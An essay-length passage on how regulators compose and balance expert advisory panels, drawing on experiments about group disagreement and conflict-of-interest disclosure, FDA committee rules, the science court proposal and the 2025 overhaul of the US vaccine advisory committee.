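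Economists disagree about whether advocacy makes decisions more accurate. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1996), Shin compared an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who hears two opposed parties. The second did strictly better, even when the first was on average as well informed as the two parties. Kim (2014), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures with Information Acquisition*, found that either arrangement can be more accurate, depending on the circumstances. A later paper by Kim found that when the two sides in a lawsuit choose their own expert witnesses, the court faces more uncertainty and decides less accurately than when a central body supplies the experts. This result gives regulators reason to worry about letting each side nominate its own panel members.

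### Advice that nobody can check

A panel can read a laboratory report for itself, but a toxicologist can say that a tumour in rats is probably irrelevant to people whether or not she believes it. *A model of expertise* (2001), by the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, studies advice like the toxicologist's. In the model, a decision-maker consults two biased experts, one after the other. Consulting both is always better than consulting one if they lean in opposite directions, but never if they lean the same way. Even with opposing experts, a single round does not bring out everything they know, though a longer debate in which they can rebut each other may.

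Opposing interests seem to correct one another partly because people believe admissions against interest. When the manufacturer's adviser concedes that the risk is at least moderate, the regulator has good reason to trust her, since she would have preferred to say it was low. A second industry adviser can only make the same sort of concession, but a campaigner can concede that the risk is no more than moderate. Together, the adviser's and the campaigner's concessions imply that the risk is moderate.

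The result depends on the decision-maker knowing how strongly each expert leans, and on both experts knowing the true answer, which experts on a disputed risk do not. When the campaigner on the additive panel says 50%, she may be exaggerating a private estimate of 30% or honestly reporting a mistaken estimate of 50%, and a rebuttal would expose only some of her mistakes. Still, the model gives a fairly clear reason for a regulator who has already heard one industry expert to hear from somebody else next.

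### Averaging twelve answers

Opposed experts might improve a panel's estimate even if none of them persuaded anybody, simply because their errors offset each other. Suppose each of n members gives an estimate equal to the truth plus a bias plus some random noise. The noise has a spread (standard deviation) of σ, and the noise of any two members has a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means that their accidental mistakes are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that they all make the same one. The expected squared error of the panel's average is then

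(average bias)² + σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

Opposite biases cancel in the first term. A larger panel reduces the second term by averaging out members' independent mistakes, but not the mistakes they share. The square root of the total gives a typical error in percentage points.

The table applies this to panels of twelve, using only invented inputs. The uncommitted members have no bias, but they know less and learned the subject from the same briefing, so their noise is large and fairly strongly correlated. The committed members know more and come from different laboratories.

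| Panel | Average bias | σ | ρ | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-view panel | 0 | 20 | 0.5 | 14.7 |
| Mixed panel, biases of +15 and −15, six against six | 0 | 10 | 0.1 | 4.2 |
| The same, nine against three | 7.5 | 10 | 0.1 | 8.6 |
| The same, all twelve on one side | 15 | 10 | 0.1 | 15.6 |
| Biases of +40 and −40, nine against three | 20 | 10 | 0.1 | 20.4 |

The evenly split panel does far better than the no-view panel largely because the example gives the committed members better information. A no-view panel with the same noise as the committed members would also have a typical error of 4.2, lower than that of every uneven panel in the table. If the committed members were as noisy and as strongly correlated as the uncommitted ones, the best mixed panel would only match the no-view panel's error of 14.7.

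These two assumptions matter about equally. Halving the no-view panel's σ while leaving its correlation at 0.5 reduces its error to 7.4. Cutting the correlation to 0.1 while leaving σ at 20 reduces the error to 8.4. Adding more people of the same sort achieves almost nothing, since even a hundred of them would have a typical error of 14.2. A regulator with a no-view panel would do better to give members more time, or to have them study the evidence separately, than to add more people.

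The larger the biases, the more evenly a mixed panel must be split to outperform the no-view panel. With biases of 15, even a panel split eleven to one is slightly better, with a typical error of 13.2. With biases of 40, a split of eight to four is still marginally better, at 14.0, but nine to three is much worse. Li's study of grant reviewers supports giving insiders a smaller σ, but we cannot infer from it how large the biases on a risk panel are.

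Equal numbers also do not guarantee that biases cancel. If the true probability for the invented additive is 15%, the six members who answered around 10% are about 5 points too low and the six who answered around 50% are about 35 points too high, so the average is about 15 points too high. The regulator can count the members on each side, but it cannot measure their biases without already knowing the true probability.

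### Experiments on groups that disagree

The formula leaves out discussion, which is the main reason for bringing a group together. Psychologists have studied how disagreement affects discussion by giving each group member only part of the evidence. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good points and six bad ones. But every student received an incomplete file, which listed three good points and three bad ones for the best candidate, and four good and two bad for each rival. Most students therefore began by preferring the wrong candidate, and groups could usually find the right one only by pooling their members' information.

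The researchers asked each student for a first choice and used the answers to form groups that agreed or disagreed. They then let the groups talk, and counted how many of the 135 chose the best candidate:

| Group | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 7% |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 62% |
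| Every member had the complete file | 100% |

Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the available facts, while groups that agreed talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. One unanimous group mentioned no facts before choosing. Groups with one dissenter succeeded as often as groups whose three members each wanted someone different.

Disagreement helped even when everyone in the group started out wrong, because it made people explain themselves. The evidence for this is not overwhelming. Among groups in which everyone started out wrong, 12 of the 46 that disagreed succeeded, compared with 2 of the 28 that agreed (p = 0.044), and nearly three-quarters of the divided groups still failed. In 1985 Stasser and Titus, who invented this type of experiment, found no benefit from disagreement, with success rates of 12% for divided groups and 24% for groups that agreed.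 Schulz-Hardt and colleagues attribute that result to the earlier design's failure to control who preferred what.

None of these students had an interest in any candidate, and they could win a music voucher only if the group got the answer right. The experiment therefore supports having members whose first opinions differ, which a no-view panel can also have. The twelve uncommitted experts already disagree, putting the additive's risk at anything from 20% to 40%. The last row of the table also supports using a neutral panel, because groups whose members had all read everything did best, and a panel that studies a complete systematic review before it meets is closest to that condition.

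A later experiment by two of the same researchers suggests a further problem for mixed-interest panels, whose members know one another's positions before they meet. According to strategy+business' *Listen First, Comment Later*, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) found that groups made better decisions when members exchanged information first and kept their opinions until the end than when they learned one another's preferences at the start.

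A neutral panel might get some of the same benefit by appointing a devil's advocate, a member told to argue the other side. Reviews that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite found that this improves group decisions, but real dissent seems to be better. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment on how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant read arguments that the researchers had written in advance but presented as coming from other members of her group. One supposed member favoured a much higher award, and the researchers told participants either that this was his true opinion or that he had been asked to play devil's advocate. The arguments were identical, so any difference in what participants thought afterwards would have come from their belief about his sincerity.

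In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers report that in an earlier comparison a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of further support for what they already believed. In their new experiment, they counted and graded the solutions people proposed. A sincere dissenter led to better results than a devil's advocate, whether the advocate was known to agree with the assigned position, was known to disagree with it, or held an unknown opinion. This supports inviting people who really hold opposed views. It is weaker support for inviting paid representatives, because if a panel believes a consultant is arguing for her fee, it may treat her as another person playing a part. People who propose more and better solutions also may not estimate probabilities more accurately.

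Wikipedia provides evidence from outside the laboratory. In *The wisdom of polarized crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) inferred editors' politics from how much they contributed to liberal or conservative articles. The study covered more than 600,000 contributors and 232,000 pages, according to UChicago News (*Politically polarized teams produce better work, analysis of Wikipedia finds*). Pages whose editors had a wider range of political leanings tended to have higher ratings on Wikipedia's six-step quality scale, in articles on politics, social issues and science. A summary by Heterodox Academy, which campaigns for a wider range of opinions in universities, adds that the mixed teams did better than both teams of moderates and teams from one side. Their debates were more competitive, but also longer and more focused on substance.

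The comparison with moderates is the closest this research comes to testing the two kinds of panel against each other, and the mixed teams' articles were rated higher. But the editors chose their own pages, so well-developed articles may have attracted people from both sides rather than resulted from their work. The ratings also measure an article's quality by Wikipedia's standards, not whether each claim is true. James Evans, one of the researchers, gives much of the credit to Wikipedia's rules, which editors can appeal to when they disagree, and expects shorter and worse conversations where such rules are missing. *Collective wisdom in polarized groups* distinguishes holding opposed views from having little contact with the other side. Wikipedia's editors hold opposed views but must work on one shared text, unlike most political opponents.

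### Fluoride in the water

In 1999 the British government asked researchers at the University of York to review the evidence on adding fluoride to drinking water, which dentists had promoted and campaigners had fought for decades. The review's advisory board included a supporter of fluoridation, Michael Lennon of the British Fluoridation Society, and two opponents, the doctor Peter Mansfield and Earl Baldwin, a member of the House of Lords. The health researcher Trevor Sheldon chaired the board, which also included specialists in research methods. The board advised on the review, while the York team assessed the studies.

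*Systematic review of water fluoridation* (McDonagh, Whiting and colleagues, 2000) included 214 studies, which the team rated as low to moderate quality. Fluoridation appeared to raise the proportion of children without tooth decay by a median of about 15 percentage points. It also appeared to cause more tooth mottling than its supporters usually suggested, with an estimated 12.5% of people in fluoridated areas having marks noticeable enough to trouble them. The team found no clear evidence of other harms, such as cancer or broken bones, but thought the research too weak to justify much confidence.

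Neither side got the answer it had campaigned for, as one would hope from a board that included both. However, the York team might have graded the studies just as severely without campaigners watching, so we cannot credit the board with this result. The two sides shared a procedure but went on disagreeing about policy. Some supporters announced that the review had shown fluoridation to be safe, and Sheldon publicly objected that it had not.

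### Forecasters who disagreed about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried more directly to make opponents correct each other. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction by 2100. The concerned participants were all specialists in the subject, while the sceptics were mainly superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Participants read and discussed each other's arguments and looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk.

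The concerned group's median estimate was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, and neither group moved substantially towards the other. The researchers expected one of the best cruxes to close only about 1 percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap. The two groups were much closer on a broader question, whether AI would have severe negative effects on humanity within the next thousand years, where the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of the disagreement was apparently about timing and how bad an outcome must be to count, which is useful for an official to know even without agreement.

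Averaging would not have given a panel of these people a reliable estimate, because the result depends on the type of average used, and that choice has nothing to do with AI. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer for small probabilities, is about 1.5%. An official might well act on the first figure and ignore the second.

An earlier and larger project by the institute, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, provides some checks on accuracy. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions, worked in teams and tried to persuade one another. They too remained far apart on the long-run danger from AI. In 2025 the institute scored the short-term questions whose answers had become known. Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, and accuracy was not noticeably related to how much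 people worried about the distant future. The scores therefore give no reason to prefer either camp's estimate for 2100.

Both groups also underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One did so in July 2025. The groups' Brier scores for the question are about 0.95 and 0.84, far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored. Although the groups disagreed about the danger of AI, their errors about its progress were in the same direction, so any average of their forecasts would also have been badly wrong.

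### How opposition fails

That shared mistake fits Longino's warning that nobody criticises the assumptions every member holds. Members who look opposed may also have interests in common, as the FDA votes of people with ties to a sponsor's competitors suggested. A consultant and a campaigner may even share an interest in prolonging the dispute, since neither would have much work if the panel found the additive's risk trivial and well understood.

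Sometimes one side is missing. Manufacturers can hire toxicologists, and campaign groups can usually find one who agrees with them, but people who would pay more for food if a cheap preservative disappeared are unlikely to have an expert. If the manufacturer's consultant gives false reassurance and no panel member has a reason to challenge it, the panel is in the same position as the naive regulator facing a silent company. Calling the panel "mixed" because its members come from several companies or professions would make this worse by discouraging anyone from looking for the missing side.

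Unequal resources can mislead a panel even when both sides are present and every study is honest. Suppose any given study of the additive is equally likely to suggest harm or safety. The manufacturer pays for ten studies and publishes the five that suggest safety. The campaigners can afford two and publish the one that suggests harm. The panel sees five studies suggesting safety and one suggesting harm, although the twelve carried out were evenly split. Giving each side the same number of seats would not correct this. The panel would need to know about the unpublished studies or have money to commission its own.

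Finally, members may bargain when they are supposed to argue. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues describe groups that negotiate from their members' first preferences before going through the evidence, so that facts known to only one person never come up. Bargaining also rewards exaggeration. Suppose six campaigners on the additive panel think the risk is 50%, six consultants think it is 10%, and the panel will average their estimates. The campaigners can raise the average from 30% to 40% by saying 70%. The consultants cannot go below zero, so they can only bring it back down to 35%. For any risk that is probably small, the side that wants a high number has more room to exaggerate. A regulator can remove much of the incentive by asking for both estimates, with the reasons for each, and not insisting on a single agreed figure.

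## Declaring interests, and separating those who inform from those who decide

Committees usually deal with a member's interest, such as consulting work for the manufacturer, by having her declare it and then take part like everyone else. The committee keeps her knowledge and can discount her opinion. This works only if her colleagues discount it by roughly the right amount and declaring the interest doesn't make her advice worse. Experiments give some reason to doubt both conditions.

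### Advice about a jar of coins

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, randomly assigned 147 students either to guess the value of six jars of coins or to advise the guessers. The figures here come from Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title. Guessers saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more the closer their guesses were to its value. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Each adviser then wrote a suggested value on a form for an anonymous guesser.

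The jars were worth $18.16 on average. Some advisers earned more if the guess of a jar's value was accurate, and the researchers printed this on the form. The others earned more if the guess was too high. For about half of these, the researchers left the incentive off the form, and for the rest they printed it in large bold type under the advice.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
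|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4. Guessers moved further away from the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. The $1.33 rise in their average guess was not statistically significant (p = 0.19), but the increase in their errors was (p < 0.01).

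The average guess after disclosure was almost exactly right, but only because the inflated advice happened to offset students' tendency to underestimate coins in a jar. Individual guesses were further from the truth, some too high and some too low. Cain therefore also measured errors against the private estimates of advisers who were paid for accuracy. On that measure, disclosure raised the average error from $4.52 to $6.20.

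Cain and colleagues offer two reasons why advisers exaggerated more after disclosure. An adviser who expects the listener to discount her advice may exaggerate it to compensate. She may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. They examined both explanations in later experiments, published as *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

Listeners may discount too little because a number is hard to ignore once they have heard it. In another experiment in the dissertation, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted their answer to be too high or too low. Students' answers followed the suggestions, and the warnings made no significant difference.

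Students guessing at coins know far less than toxicologists reading studies, so Cain and colleagues ran a follow-up in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of local houses from detailed information and kept the same adviser for four rounds. This time disclosure led people to discount the advice significantly, which tended to make their estimates more accurate. But its overall effect on their earnings was similar to that in the first experiment.

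Other experiments have also found that disclosure can make advice more biased. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) reports a new coin-jar experiment in which advisers could build a reputation. Advisers were fairly honest while their conflict was hidden, but gave biased advice once the researchers introduced disclosure. The Association for Psychological Science's *No Conflict* describes another experiment, in which advisers could not avoid the conflict. Those who had to disclose it were much more likely to give biased advice, and their clients trusted them less but still lost money.

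### When declaring an interest helps

Disclosure can also improve advice. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that the effect depends on whether advisers think people in their position should put the client or themselves first, because disclosure reminds them of that norm. It typically reduced bias among professional financial and medical advisers, whose training often emphasises the client. A toxicologist on a risk panel is probably more like these professionals than like a student paid to exaggerate the value of a jar of coins. But if she thinks of the manufacturer as her client, disclosure could increase her bias.

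Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are sceptical of the experiments more favourable to disclosure, arguing that it works best in laboratories where it is unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. A consultant who sincerely believes an additive is safe shows her colleagues no sign of deliberate lying.

Declaring an interest can also make advice harder to refuse. In *Insinuation Anxiety* (2018), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain report four experiments, most of them about medical advice, in which people worried that rejecting an adviser's recommendation after a disclosure would look like an accusation. In a later review, Sah (2023) writes that disclosure reduces trust but increases the pressure to comply. Similarly, a committee member who has just heard a respected colleague declare a fee from a company may hesitate to argue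 with her about its product.

Disclosure can also harm honest experts. In six experiments with 1,766 participants, *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) found that mandatory disclosure damaged the relationship between adviser and client more than lawmakers intend, even when the advice was good. Real patients may react less. *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,903 patients whose doctors each earned more than $20,000 a year from industry. Patients who received a letter about these payments missed or cancelled no more appointments than those who did not. The patients who received the letter may have thought the payments harmless, or found it too much trouble to change doctors.

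Even if declarations do little to correct a listener's judgement, they are still useful to other people. A regulator cannot balance or exclude interests it does not know about, and nearly all the research on FDA votes relies on members' declarations. An expert who knows she will have to declare a fee may also turn it down. Deck and Tracy summarise mixed evidence on American disclosure laws for doctors. One study found that a Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of several types of drug. Another found that a federal law hardly changed the average payment, and that companies responded by paying more to fewer doctors.

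### Between full membership and exclusion

A regulator that does not trust declarations has several alternatives to excluding the expert.

| Arrangement | Information the panel keeps | Influence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration only | Everything the expert knows | Her arguments and her vote |
| Recusal from one question | Her knowledge of the other questions | None on that question, unless she lobbies colleagues outside the meeting |
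| Evidence without a vote | Her data and her answers to questions | Her arguments, and her choice of what to present |
| A cap on conflicted members | The knowledge of those it admits | Their arguments, and a minority of the votes |
| A chair free of conflicts | Everything the members know | Members' arguments and votes, but not control of the agenda |

The American College of Physicians, which writes guidelines for general medicine, limits members' roles according to how serious their conflicts of interest are. According to Medical Xpress' *ACP releases paper on methods for managing conflicts of interests* (2019), a member with a serious conflict may not write, vote or join the discussion. A member with a moderate conflict may join the discussion but may not write or vote on the topics concerned, and one with a minor conflict faces no limits. The college publishes each decision, so outsiders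 can object if they think it has classed a serious conflict as moderate.

The FDA uses most of these arrangements in some form. In *FDA Advisory Committees*, the US Government Accountability Office (2026) examined 17 meetings between 2018 and 2025 of the committees that review opioid painkillers. Out of 496 invitations to members, it counted 15 recusals and one waiver. The waiver let a member take part despite owning between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms.

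The FDA is less strict with people who speak at its meetings but do not vote. It can let a guest speaker with a conflict take part without a formal waiver if the speaker acknowledges the interest at the meeting. Of the 22 guest speakers at the opioid meetings, 15 made statements about their financial interests, which included consulting fees from drug companies. Committees may also have a non-voting member who represents industry and is exempt from the conflict rules. In April 2025 the agency said it would remove these representatives where the law allowed, to reduce the appearance of industry influence.

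Capping the share of conflicted members on a panel limits how far their votes can shift the result. If conflicted members put the additive's risk 20 points too low, three of them on a panel of twelve lower the average by 5 points, and six lower it by 10. The limit that Congress placed on the FDA in 2007, and removed in 2012, was looser because it restricted the agency's waivers overall, not the share of conflicted members on each committee.

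Requiring a chair without conflicts of interest probably loses the least information. The chair decides who speaks and when to end a discussion, and often writes the first draft. None of this requires detailed knowledge of the additive, which other members can supply. A regulator would also find a chair's bias harder to detect than a biased vote, because the chair's bias would leave some questions unasked.

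### The chest physicians' guideline

The American College of Chest Physicians combined several of these arrangements in the ninth edition of its guideline on blood clots. Methodologists (experts in research methods) without important conflicts led that edition. Specialists with a serious financial or intellectual conflict over a recommendation could not take part in deciding it, but they could still help prepare and interpret the evidence for it.

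The college settled the most controversial recommendations by anonymous vote at a conference in Atlanta in February 2011. The organisers told participants repeatedly and forcefully not to vote where they had a serious conflict of interest. Neumann, Akl and colleagues (2013), in *Low anonymous voting compliance with the novel policy*, later surveyed everyone who had attended and compared their answers with public declarations of interest.

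The guideline contained 628 recommendations, and participants voted on nine controversies. In one vote, all 14 people with a conflict abstained. In seven others, the share of conflicted people who abstained ranged from one in 19 to one in three, so in the worst case 18 people voted who should have abstained.

To see whether the ineligible votes mattered, Neumann and colleagues assumed that all of them had gone to the winning side. On that assumption, excluding them might have changed the outcome of two controversies, both about whether to use a common injected blood thinner or an alternative. This is a worst case, since some of those votes presumably went to the losing side. Several of the researchers had helped to design the policy, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failure.

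Anonymity is the obvious explanation, because nobody could see who was breaking the rule. Some specialists may also not have realised that the rule applied to them. A doctor knows whether a company pays her, but may not think of having run a relevant trial as a conflict. The organisers could have avoided both problems and still kept the votes secret by working out in advance who was eligible and giving ballots only to them.

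Participants' failure to keep the rules doesn't show whether the rules would have produced better recommendations. Most of the guideline never came to a vote in Atlanta, so the methodologists may have influenced it heavily anyway. CHEST (2023), the same college under its short name, still aims for panels free of both financial and intellectual conflicts.

### The science court

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a stricter separation. *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) recounts that he distrusted ordinary advisory committees because their members often had preconceived ideas. He wanted scientists on each side of a dispute to argue before judges who were scientists from neighbouring fields. In 1975 he added cross-examination. The judges would publish findings of fact and leave policy to others. In a dispute about the additive, the manufacturer's toxicologist and the campaigner would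 be advocates, and a cancer statistician might be a judge. NIH's panels later separated speakers from panelists in a similar way.

President Ford's administration set up a task force, which Kantrowitz chaired. It added a useful first step, in which the two sides would list the facts they agreed on. In September 1976 about 250 people discussed the plan at a conference in Leesburg, Virginia, and by the following January leaders of the main scientific societies had endorsed a trial. Mazur, who was on the task force, says in *The Science Court* (1993) that Jimmy Carter then replaced Ford and had other priorities. People later suggested using the court for a dispute over a power line's route in Minnesota, but it never heard that case or any other of similar size.

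The press nicknamed the plan a "science court", which made it sound as if a tribunal would decide what was true. Barry Casper objected that choosing which facts matter already involves political values. Richard Talbott thought that anyone competent to judge a technical dispute would probably have firm views on it. Taking judges from neighbouring fields partly answers Talbott's objection, although they would need time to learn the subject.

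Mazur and Kantrowitz ran a few small trials at universities. In one, Mazur refereed a dispute about whether the electromagnetic fields around high-voltage lines in New York State were dangerous. Scientists on opposing sides had testified at the same hearings but had never discussed their disagreements directly. Mazur asked the two scientists who warned of danger for a list of factual claims and sent it to their opponents. The opponents called the claims vague and untestable. The two scientists rewrote their list, and their opponents mostly found it much improved.

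According to Mazur, the opponents in these trials disagreed about fewer facts than they had expected, and nobody could settle the remaining disagreements with the available data. He concluded that the judges were unnecessary and that a referee could instead help the two sides write down what they agreed and disagreed on. Mazur had promoted the idea, and his impression is based on a handful of informal exercises whose results nobody checked against later evidence.

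Mazur's conclusion also does not quite suit a risk review. A regulator that learns only that the cancer question is unresolved still has to decide what to do about the additive, and needs to know whether the chance that it causes cancer is 5% or 50%. The toxicologist and the campaigner will not agree on that number, so somebody else has to estimate it.

Mazur also noticed that the side losing the policy fight always wanted to take part in a science court, while the winning side had to be persuaded. This obstacle may be the main reason science courts are rare. The manufacturer of an additive already on sale, for example, has little to gain from a public cross-examination. Unlike a university, a regulator could make taking part a condition of keeping the licence.

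### What FDA committee members would prefer

People who have served on committees tend to favour a compromise. In July 2024, 3D Communications sent a survey to 1,654 past and current members of FDA committees, and 414 replied, according to HBW Insight's *Current, Former US FDA Advisory Committee Members' Reform Idea* (2024). One question concerned experts with fully disclosed conflicts, in cases where experts without conflicts are difficult to recruit, such as rare diseases. 3D Communications' *FDA's Use of Advisory Committees* (2024) gives the 406 answers:

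- 273 people (67%) would admit such an expert without a vote.
- 94 (23%) would give the expert a vote.
- 39 (10%) would not invite the expert at all.

3D Communications prepares companies to appear before these committees, so its clients have an interest in who sits on them. Three-quarters of the people it contacted did not reply. The question also offered only three options, and dozens of respondents commented that their answer depended on the type of conflict.

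In their comments, members disagreed about whether there are enough experts without conflicts. One member, who had served on many committees, wrote that most people without conflicts "do not understand the science/issues". Another denied that there was a shortage, and said that the FDA had already received a list of suitable experts without conflicts. We can't tell from the survey who is right, because committee members know how a meeting felt but rarely find out whether a different set of people would have judged the drug more accurately.

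### Influence without a vote

The compromise that two-thirds of the respondents chose depends on non-voting experts having little influence. Some members doubted this. One wrote that non-voting members have "virtually the same impact as voting members", and another wrote that a biased investigator with a strong voice can swing a whole committee.

They could be right, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose eleven members of the additive panel think the risk is 30%, and the twelfth, the manufacturer's consultant, thinks it is 10%. If she votes but persuades nobody, the panel's average falls from 30% to 28.3%. If she has no vote but each of the others moves a fifth of the way towards her figure, it falls to 26%. If she both votes and persuades them that far, it falls to 24.7%. Taking away her vote would therefore remove only about a quarter of her effect. On a panel of twelve that averages its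 estimates, an expert changes the result more by persuading than by voting once her colleagues move more than a twelfth of the way towards her figure.

The coin-jar experiment is direct evidence that advisers can sway a decision they have no say in. Advisers who secretly profited from high guesses gave advice that was $3.68 higher than that of advisers paid for accuracy, and the people they advised guessed $2.60 higher. Guesses therefore rose by about 71 cents for each dollar of exaggeration. When the advisers' interest was disclosed, their advice was $7.68 higher and the guesses were $3.93 higher, or about 51 cents for each dollar. Disclosure made guessers more sceptical, but their guesses were still pushed further upward because the advice was more exaggerated.

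Members of a risk panel read the studies and hear other experts, so they should be harder to sway than these guessers, who had little else to go on. The studies of FDA votes also found no clear sign that conflicted members swayed whole committees. But an adviser's influence could be far below 51 cents in the dollar and still exceed that of one vote in twelve.

The premise therefore seems wrong as a general rule, though removing an expert's vote still has some value. A single vote can decide the matter when a committee is split six to six, and an expert who has no vote cannot trade it for a colleague's support. To limit her influence further, the panel could ask for her data in writing, hear from someone who disagrees with her, and have both leave before it deliberates. One respondent to the survey proposed a closed session of this kind. A regulator that collected members' private estimates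 before the meeting could collect them again after the consultant had spoken. If the average fell from 30% to 26%, the regulator would know roughly how much she had moved the panel and could ask members which of her arguments had convinced them.

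## Who decides that a panel is balanced

An official who bars experts with financial ties needs a definition of a tie and a declaration from each candidate. Balancing a panel takes more judgement. A panel is balanced if its members hold the positions that deserve a hearing, in proportions that do not settle the answer beforehand. Someone therefore has to list the positions, decide which deserve a hearing and divide the seats among them before filling any.

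These choices can determine the result. Suppose the regulator of the invented additive has 40 qualified candidates. Twelve have worked for manufacturers and put the risk of bowel cancer at about 10%. Twelve hold public grants to study the additive's harms and put it at about 50%. The other sixteen have neither connection and put it at about 30%. The table shows a panel's expected average estimate under different rules for choosing members.

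| Rule | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Draw from all 40 at random | 30% |
| Exclude anyone who has worked for a manufacturer | 39% |
| Exclude anyone with a grant to study the harms | 21% |
| Equal numbers of manufacturers' experts and grant holders | 30% |
| Equal numbers of manufacturers' experts and unconnected experts | 20% |
| Equal numbers of grant holders and unconnected experts | 40% |

An official could defend any of these rules in public, because each exclusion keeps out people with something at stake and each equal split balances two groups that disagree. But if she knows roughly what the candidates think, she can pick the rule that produces the answer she wants. The exclusions give her almost as much room to do this as the balancing rules.

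### A law that requires balance

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 to make the committees that advise the US government more accountable. The Act requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work the committee has to do. It also requires agencies to guard against inappropriate influence by special interests or by the official who appoints the members.

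The Act does not list the points of view that a committee must include, so a judge who enforces it may have to decide which ones are needed. In 1989 a federal appeals court in Washington considered a complaint that a committee on bacteria in food had no consumer representatives. Each of the three judges wrote a separate opinion. One thought the committee was balanced enough for its technical task, another thought the Act gave courts no usable standard, and the third would have ruled for the consumer groups.

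Later courts have been more willing to review balance, but they give agencies a lot of freedom. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler* (2020), the federal appeals court in Boston held that judges could hear claims that a committee was unbalanced, but accepted that an agency can consider many points of view and balance them in different ways. A court can therefore reject a committee even if it cannot specify the right membership.

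### Seventeen members removed

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends how Americans should use vaccines, and the law requires private insurers to cover the vaccines it recommends at no cost to patients. On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, removed all 17 members. He cited their financial ties to drug companies, according to The Defender. Its publisher is Children's Health Defense, a campaign group that Kennedy once led and that has tried to join a lawsuit over the committee.

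Declared conflicts of interest on the committee had become rare. In August 2025, Genevieve Kanter and her colleagues reported in *JAMA* that about two in five ACIP members had declared a conflict in 2000, but only about one in twenty in 2024. At the 2024 rate, a rule against declared conflicts would have removed about one of the 17 members. A rule that also counted old grants and consulting work would have removed more, but Kennedy dismissed everyone without checking each member against any such rule.

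He announced the first replacements two days later and appointed others in September and the following January. Several had publicly expressed doubts about vaccines. Retsef Levi, a professor of operations management, had called for an immediate end to the use of mRNA vaccines against COVID-19.

The new committee soon changed several recommendations:

- In June 2025 it voted against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, the preservative for which the Immunization Safety Review Committee had rejected a link with autism in 2004.
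- In September it stopped recommending COVID-19 vaccination as routine and left the decision to patients and their doctors.
- In December it voted 8 to 3 to leave hepatitis B vaccination, including the dose at birth, to parents' individual decisions if the mother tests negative for the virus.

The new members did not all agree in the December vote, but that does not show the committee was balanced. A panel with nine members leaning one way and three the other can also split, and its average view may still be far from the truth.

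The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had already sued over an earlier change to vaccine policy, and they added the new appointments to their case. The two sides disagreed about which committee was unbalanced. AAI, the society of immunologists, had filed a brief supporting the medical groups, and its *Federal Court Blocks U.S. Vaccine Policy Overhaul* (2026) describes many of the new members as lacking expertise and holding clear anti-vaccine views. Siri, a lawyer who has often brought cases about vaccines, argues in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit* that the old members were one-sided because they promoted vaccines with little regard for safety. Siri thinks the new committee was at least a move toward balance, since some of its members promoted vaccines and others worried about harm.

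The immunologists judge balance by the range of opinion among vaccine specialists, while Siri compares the number of people who promote vaccines with the number who question their safety. If most specialists think the benefits far outweigh the harms, a committee that looks balanced by one standard will look biased by the other.

### What the judge decided

In *Defendants' Response to Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the government argued that ACIP was fairly balanced and complied with the Act. It pointed out that every member had an advanced degree and that their expertise spanned many clinical and research backgrounds.

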